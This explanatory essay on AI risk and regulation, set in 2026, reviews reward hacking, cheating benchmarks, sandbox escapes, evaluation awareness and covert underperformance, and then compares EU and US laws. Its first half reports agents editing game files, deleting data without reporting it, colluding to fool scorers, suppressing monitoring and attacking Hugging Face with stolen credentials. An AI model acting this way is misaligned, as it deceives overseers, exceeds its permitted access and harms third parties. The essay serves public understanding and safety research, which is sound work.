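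The balance also depends on the kind of harm. A software company can release a fix within days of learning about an attack, so openness helps defenders even when it also helps attackers. Vaccines and treatments take much longer, and most people who use a general model lose little if it knows less about dangerous viruses. There is therefore a much stronger case for leaving such knowledge out of an open model, or for not releasing the model, than for withholding a model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer has to decide this before release, using tests that try to remove the safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can try the same.

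## Could developers lose control of such a model?

Misuse requires somebody who means harm. But an agent could also do damage while carrying out an ordinary request, and its developer might be unable to stop it. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has five steps:

1. Training rewards behaviour that scores well.
2. Behaviour that scores well can differ from what the developer wanted.
3. A capable agent with wide access can act on the difference.
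4. If the agent behaves better when it seems to be under test, tests make it look safer than it is.
5. A much more capable agent could therefore do great harm before anyone noticed, and could keep people from shutting it down.

Nobody disputes that training rewards high scores, and in 2026 experiments and real incidents showed agents exploiting the difference between a good score and the intended result. There is less evidence that tests mislead developers. No agent is known to have permanently escaped human control, so the claim that one could is an extrapolation from what weaker agents have done.

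### How training can reward cheating

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. In a simple example, the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game but hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, sometimes by editing the file that stored the board.

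Reinforcement learning can make such behaviour more common, because it strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose an agent can solve a programming task honestly with probability *q*. It can also cheat, say by rewriting the program that checks its answer, and this fools the check with probability *r*. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the successful cheats, which then earn nothing. On average, cheating earns more than honest work when

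*r* × (1 − *c*) > *q*

If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, cheats work 95% of the time and the reviewer catches half of the cheats, cheating is rewarded in 47.5% of attempts, so training favours it. To reverse this, the reviewer would have to catch about 58% of cheats, or just over 5% if honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time. A better model therefore has less to gain from cheating on the same tasks, although developers usually move on to harder ones. Cheats that the reviewer misses are still rewarded, so training can also teach a model to hide its cheating instead of giving it up.

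Anthropic found in August that models trained in ways that taught them to cheat later misbehaved more seriously, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

A system built for one task can also learn the wrong thing. The telephone company's classifier might learn to treat any message containing "refund" as a billing complaint, even when the customer has a different problem. But the worst it can do is choose the wrong category. It has no passwords or tools, and since it cannot tell a test message from a real one, it can't behave better during tests. A company could connect a narrow system to something dangerous, such as a trading account, but the system could take only the actions that engineers had built into it.

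### How often agents cheat

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
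| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Differences between models next to each other in the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

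Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. With no warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, which would be more worrying in a real company.

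Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anyone to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When agents could see a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no examples to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not. A company that runs hundreds of agents on one project therefore can't predict how they will behave together by testing one alone.

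Anthropic tests more directly whether its models respect limits on their access. It puts them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

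### Whether good test results can be trusted

A falling rate of misbehaviour in tests could mean that a model has become better behaved, or that it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of all other situations. It will misbehave in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of its rate outside tests.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that they may do so more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Neither finding proves that a model behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later. It could behave differently because test tasks look artificial, but in either case the test no longer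 measures what the model will do in real use.

### What has happened outside the tests

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered loss of control as a type of malfunction, alongside more ordinary failures such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. It judged that agents make such failures more dangerous because people have fewer chances to step in. Existing methods reduced failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. The report's experts thought that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas.

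METR's evidence from the first half of the year was similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, focused mainly on rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission and outside their developer's control. METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, and the agents seemed far from able to keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

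Most of what ordinary users report is much less serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about agents that work properly, so they don't show how common such failures are. They do show that agents overstep outside laboratories too. The most common specific complaint was overeagerness, where the agent did more than the user had asked.

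The UK's AI Security Institute reported in the summer on cheating in its own hacking tests. It defined cheating as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbade. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models cheated, and when the institute asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. No prompt encouraged the cheating, and the institute's automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests.

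The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI was running agents on a hacking benchmark in a sandbox meant to keep them offline. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents then escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. They seem to have been looking for the benchmark's answers, which is similar to the chess result but on a much larger scale.

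California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into other outside databases and gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet, and there is no public list of the 80 cases, so some may have been trivial. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state accuses the company of refusing to give details in response to subpoenas.

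California calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson adds that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The British tests support the claim that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, and METR's president also discussed industry-wide patterns in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

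Boone also says OpenAI discovered this autumn that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. METR's earlier collection had no case of agents doing this effectively, which had been one of the more reassuring facts about them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic publishes an estimate of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would often prevent the worst harm. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour or aims differ from what its developer intended.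 If serious, widespread misalignment did exist, though, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would work.

METR examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

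The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities has to be revised as those abilities grow, and they are growing quickly. If safeguards or good training kept the risk low, it might stay low in a more capable model.

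### The case for less alarm

Sceptics can point out that many of these tests are contrived. Palisade gave models a game they could not win honestly, and Anthropic deliberately weakened its sandbox. Some tests also give agents access to the answers. The US standards agency NIST audited older test records and describes agents that solved tasks with information they would not have in the real situation. An agent that finds a solution online may only be doing what a good programmer does, in which case the test is at fault.

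This objection is strong against high cheating rates on badly designed tests, but weaker against Gray Swan's scenarios, which are ordinary tasks, and against the agents that ignored an explicit ban in Kouremetis's experiment. It doesn't apply to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test.

Another objection, which California makes in its complaint, is that these are ordinary engineering faults. The state dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack foreseeable, alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision in an easily exploited sandbox. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out safeguards while experimenting with its models. On this view, the remedy is better sandboxes, closer monitoring and fewer passwords within the models' reach.

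Those remedies would help, whatever one thinks about the longer term. But these agents found a way out of a badly sealed environment, which ordinary software would not look for. The sandbox has to be secure against the model inside it, so its security must improve whenever models get better at hacking. This will not be easy, as GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into the hardest network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

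Sceptics can also say that the scores are improving. Anthropic's figure for using outside credentials or files fell from 39% to about 3%, and Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests. This is probably at least partly real progress. But Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or taught it to do well on the companies' alignment tests. This is less of a problem for Gray Swan's results because it keeps its test items private.

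Lower rates don't guarantee less harm either. If cheating falls from 5% of runs to 1% while people run ten times as many agents, the number of cheats doubles. Rare, severe failures may also matter most. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke) estimates the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions and finds that the costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total. Two curves fit the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 on one curve and about $760,000 on the other. A test with a few hundred runs is too small to find failures that rare.

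### Why experts' probabilities differ so much

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% in September 2026, while still rating current models as low-risk.

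Other estimates are lower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the median estimate among AI experts was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, it was 0.38%.

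These people were partly answering different questions. A decade is much shorter than the time to 2100, and humanity could lose control of its future without dying out. But their numbers would differ widely even if they had all answered the same question, because the answer depends on several uncertain conditions. For example, one route to catastrophe would require that developers build agents capable enough to take control, the agents pursue a harmful goal, testers miss this, the agents have enough access, and people fail to stop them. The probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the probabilities of these five conditions, each calculated assuming that the earlier ones hold.

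| Probability given to each condition | Probability that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Small differences in the answers add up, so someone who answers 80% for each of the five conditions gets a total about ten times as high as someone who answers 50%. The method can also understate the risk, because a catastrophe might happen without all five conditions being met.

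New evidence has done little to settle the matter. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.1%, and both think an incident like the attack on Hugging Face is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Their estimates should rise to about 33% and 0.2%, so they still disagree about as much as before, though both have responded sensibly. They may also disagree about whether a finding should raise or lower their estimates, since one person takes a low cheating rate as a sign of good training and another as a sign that the model has recognised the test. Cotra says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so no agreed result could prove either of them wrong.

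People's choice of work may widen the gap. People who worry most about AI are more likely to study its dangers for a living, and many of the people who build it have a financial stake in its success.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether discussion could narrow the gap between 22 experts and forecasters, half of them worried about AI risk and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. For the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a collapse in population, the worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 29%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm, which depends partly on how far AI speeds up its own development.

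## Which risks do ethical frameworks and laws single out?

Lawmakers have to specify which dangers a law covers before experts agree on how likely those dangers are. The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their purpose. A program that screens job applications would be high-risk and face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* traces this structure to EU product liability law, in which each product has one well-defined purpose.

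A general model has no intended purpose until somebody gives it one. A telephone company can use the same model to sort complaints and to rank job applicants. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, therefore criticised the proposed Act for relying so heavily on intended purpose.

MLex, a news service that covers regulation, gives an awkward hypothetical example in which OpenAI forbids customers to screen CVs with ChatGPT but makes an exception for a few valuable clients. Either all of ChatGPT would become high-risk, which seems unfair to everyone else, or the same model would count as two systems with different purposes.

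Under Article 25 of the final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a company that uses a general-purpose AI system for a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. This settles who is responsible, but the company would then have to vouch for a model whose training data it may never have seen.

### Safeguards designed for narrow tools

Ethical guidance has the same problem. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines the guidance available to police forces, including documents from Britain's College of Policing and INTERPOL. Such guidance typically covers whether a tool is accurate, unbiased and explainable, and who is accountable for its results.

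These questions suit a program that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend. The person either reoffends or doesn't, so developers can count errors and compare error rates between ethnic groups. They can also vary the inputs to see which change the score. Narrow police tools have caused harm too, but researchers could find and measure their flaws.

Suppose an officer asks a general model to summarise a witness statement. Two good summaries may share almost no sentences, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if everything in it is true. The wording can also be biased, for example if the model describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". The model can give a fluent explanation of its answer, but experiments have found that such explanations often leave out what determined the answer.

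Most guidance relies on a person to check the output. Suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to summarise a case file, including 45 minutes to read it. If a model writes the summary in one minute, the officer still has to read the file to notice an omission, so a proper check leaves a saving of only 14 minutes. Glancing at the summary saves almost the whole hour but won't reveal what is missing.

Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can reliably separate high-stakes uses from low-stakes ones. Even a seemingly clerical task like summarising an incident report becomes high-stakes if a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether a child is in danger. The EU's AI Act faces the same problem. It treats many police uses as high-risk but exempts systems that pose no significant risk, and the maker of a summarising tool could claim that exemption.

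They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where possible and pause operational use of general models until researchers can test them for particular police tasks. Their paper presents an argument without an experiment, and it goes too far in treating every system built on a general model as general, however narrow its task. A police force could measure the accuracy of a model that only assigns crime reports to one of ten categories, as Weisser and Lukassen did with customers' messages. The argument is much stronger for systems that write summaries and assessments in free text.

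### Regulating the use or the model

Chatbots became popular while European institutions were negotiating the AI Act, and lawmakers began to consider rules for the models themselves. According to a 2023 document from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, the Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways, while the European Parliament wanted requirements for foundation models. Microsoft (2023) objected that the Council's text would essentially classify every system without a specific purpose as high-risk. Google (2023) wanted to limit regulation to systems deployed in high-risk applications and add a code of practice.

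Both companies had a commercial interest in lighter duties for developers, but there is a good argument for regulating uses. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, point out that the same fault can be trivial in one use and serious in another. An occasional invented detail does little harm in a summary of a film review but could be expensive in a summary of a legal contract. In brainstorming for a story, invention may even be what the user wants. A single standard for the model would be too strict for film reviews or too lax for contracts. The deployer also knows who will read the output and what they will do with it, which the developer usually doesn't.

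The case for regulating the model itself is strongest where harm does not depend on any declared use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had chosen a purpose for them. Criminals also don't declare what they will use a model for. If thousands of companies build on one model, it makes little sense for each of them to test whether it can help make a biological weapon, because most couldn't run the test and none could retrain a closed model that failed it.

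Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest a sensible way to divide the work in their University of California, Berkeley guide, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They assign each task to whoever in the supply chain has substantially better information about it, or ability to act on it, than the others. The developer would test for dangerous knowledge of viruses, and the telephone company would test how the model sorts complaints. The final AI Act divides duties roughly this way, with one set of rules for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models.

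### What each instrument covers

The table compares the main laws with several influential documents that have no legal force. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The EU's code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only the most capable models. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, and the UN General Assembly set it up to assess evidence without recommending policy.

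| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main risks named | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Not binding | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; also bias and privacy | Nothing enforceable; signatories agree to cooperate |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* | In force | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Test models, including by attacking them; reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect models from theft and attack |
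| *Safety and Security Chapter* | Voluntary | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Assess these four risks and look for others; reduce them until they are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mass casualties or very large damage from weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers |
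| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Scientific assessment | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Nothing |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Preliminary scientific assessment | Misuse and loss of control; also mental health, human rights, jobs, concentrated power and the environment | Nothing |
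| Barrett and colleagues | Voluntary | Correlated bias and failures; misuse; manipulation; damage to democracy; loss of control | Set limits on acceptable risk; check them before major stages of development or release |

Misuse and loss of control appear in every row, at least implicitly. Barrett and colleagues most directly name the danger of shared models.

The word "systemic" has two meanings in these documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that are broad effects of widespread use. Inside Privacy lists effects on jobs and human autonomy, and cites a study in which doctors found 6% fewer tumours in colonoscopies after several months of working with AI. A terrorist making a weapon with a model's help would instead count as malicious use, and an agent escaping control would count as a malfunction.

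Both of these would be systemic risks under EU law. The AI Act defines such risks as ones that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread through products built on the models. The first condition probably excludes some widespread harms. For example, Sivakumar and colleagues found similar stereotypes in small and large models, so it is hard to call these stereotypes specific to the most capable models, even if they affect millions of people.

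Developers who follow the code have to assess the four risks in the table every time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a cycle in which the developer estimates how likely and severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, adds safeguards if it isn't, and reassesses it. ALLAI (2025) explains that developers do this before major decisions such as a release or a large training run. Developers must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights or democratic processes, but they have more discretion over which of these to pursue.

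### California's definition of a catastrophe

The EU definition contains no number of deaths, but California's does. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

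- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A numerical threshold makes the law clearer, but it also limits which harms count. If criminals used a model to defraud 10,000 people of $150,000 each, the victims would lose $1.5 billion, but the definition would probably not cover the fraud because each case would be a separate incident. It would probably also exclude suicides linked to chatbots, which happen one at a time. California regulates companion chatbots under another law, SB 243.

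California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain warning signs even if fewer than 50 people have died. One example is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the act close to SB 53.

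These laws mainly require large developers to publish how they manage risk, follow what they publish, and report when something goes wrong. They do not require a state official to approve a model before release. A developer could therefore comply with much of the law while publishing a weak safety framework, although its weakness would be public.

### What applies in Europe now

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

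| EU rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
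| Most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Most duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU therefore planned at first to regulate uses, but as of December 2026 its rules for models are in force while those for most high-risk uses are not. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties of every developer of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. According to AI Tech Connect, the Commission can now request documents from developers, evaluate their models and ask for changes.

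The new bans offer a useful answer to the intended-purpose problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to systems designed to make the forbidden images, and to other systems if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A general image model can therefore fall under the ban even if its developer never wanted anyone to make such images. Users break the rule only if they make or alter such images on purpose.

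This works because lawmakers already knew which images they wanted to prevent. Such a rule would be much harder to write for an ability that nobody has thought of yet. The code's broader search for risks is better suited to unforeseen abilities, but it leaves more to the developer's judgment.

The amendment also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same company group as the model's developer, such as OpenAI's own chatbot. If a hospital uses a tool that another company built on OpenAI's model, national authorities will usually supervise the tool. They may need information from the AI Office to tell whether a fault lies in the tool or in the model.

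### Proposals and practice in Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that three major proposals are before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how much they would control developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most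 of its measures would not start for 18 months.

A limit on the pace of progress would address the risk that models speed up the development of better models. Current laws mostly treat this acceleration, if at all, as a cause of other risks. The liability rule would matter in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the developer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. Lawmakers have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, so their definition may be broad enough to ban useful products or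 too narrow to cover dangerous ones. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

Meanwhile, the government has begun to influence model releases without a new law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department issued the export control directive that made Claude Fable 5 unavailable, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

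This approach can take effect faster than legislation, and officials may see dangers that a company has missed. But in early November the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so outsiders can't tell which risks officials look for, what test result would stop a model's release, or whether officials treat competing companies alike.

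### What the lists leave out

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The 2026 edition concentrates on what it calls emerging risks and no longer treats those five topics as separate categories. The preliminary report of the UN-appointed panel covers more of them than the 2026 edition does, but it is not binding.

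Bias gets more attention in laws about how AI is used. Piorkowski and colleagues cite a New York City law that requires a bias audit for automated hiring tools and makes employers tell candidates about the tools. Such an audit is better at finding discrimination than a general test of the model, because it examines the decisions people receive. In the EU, though, the rules for high-risk hiring systems won't apply until December 2027. The July amendment does help by now letting developers and deployers of a wider range of AI use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Without data on ethnicity, for example, it is hard to check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently.

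Models also work much worse in some languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". In a hospital, errors like these could cause a death, even if the model has none of the abilities that would make it count as frontier.

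A law about dangerous models can't easily address job losses, because a model can put people out of work while doing exactly what its developer intended, and no safety test would reveal a fault. Governments usually deal with unemployment through training, benefits and taxes, but the panel warns that tax revenue could fall if income shifts from workers to the owners of AI companies.

Safety rules can worsen another risk, the concentration of power. In 2025, according to the panel, companies produced 91% of notable AI models, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China had 15%. If every developer had to pay for the same expensive tests, large companies could afford them more easily than new competitors. The laws' thresholds partly reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. Rules that let officials hold back a model also give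 the government more power, which officials could use to favour a company or punish a critic.

The environmental effects are large and growing, but poorly measured. The panel lists energy, water, greenhouse gases, scarce minerals and electronic waste, and notes that there is no standard way to report them over an AI system's whole life. The EU requires developers to document the known or estimated energy use of their general-purpose models but sets no limit on it. A limit on each model might not achieve much, because the total environmental effect also depends on how many people use the model and where its electricity comes from.

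Some frameworks and laws deliberately exclude military uses. The UN General Assembly confined the panel to non-military matters, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. These rules may therefore not cover an army's use of an ability that a company must treat as a serious danger in its commercial model.

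### Is catastrophe a distraction?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the best-known case that talk of powerful future AI draws attention away from harms companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They made it in a March 2023 response to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Such talk can also benefit the companies, because a warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. If people see the machine as the danger, they may not blame those who chose to deploy it.

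Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics could see this as confirmation of their point, but many academic researchers with no AI company to promote also signed it.

Those who consider laws on catastrophe overdue reply that courts and regulators can correct many harms after they happen, but not extinction. Even for smaller disasters, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if the damage would exceed everything the company owns. The panel adds that governments face an evidence dilemma, because proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. This argument also supports earlier action on present harms, since a generation of workers may lose their first jobs before economists agree on the cause.

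Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Immediate harms remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that the two concerns do not simply compete for public attention, but weaker evidence about parliaments and regulators, whose time is limited.

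The EU's recent choices can be read either way. In a recent amendment, it postponed its rules on hiring and policing but kept those on the most powerful models. This seems to support the critics, but the EU's stated reasons were that technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late. The same amendment banned AI systems that make fake intimate images, a harm that is already common.

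Both camps also want independent testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which can expose a biased model as well as a dangerous one. They compete more directly for skilled staff, since the panel finds that most governments, even in rich countries, lack people with the technical knowledge to keep up with AI. An evaluator who spends a month testing a model's knowledge of viruses has less time to test it for bias against job applicants.

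## How do laws decide which models are covered?

A law about dangerous models needs a test that lets developers know, ideally before they build a model, whether the law covers it. The EU, California and New York all count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

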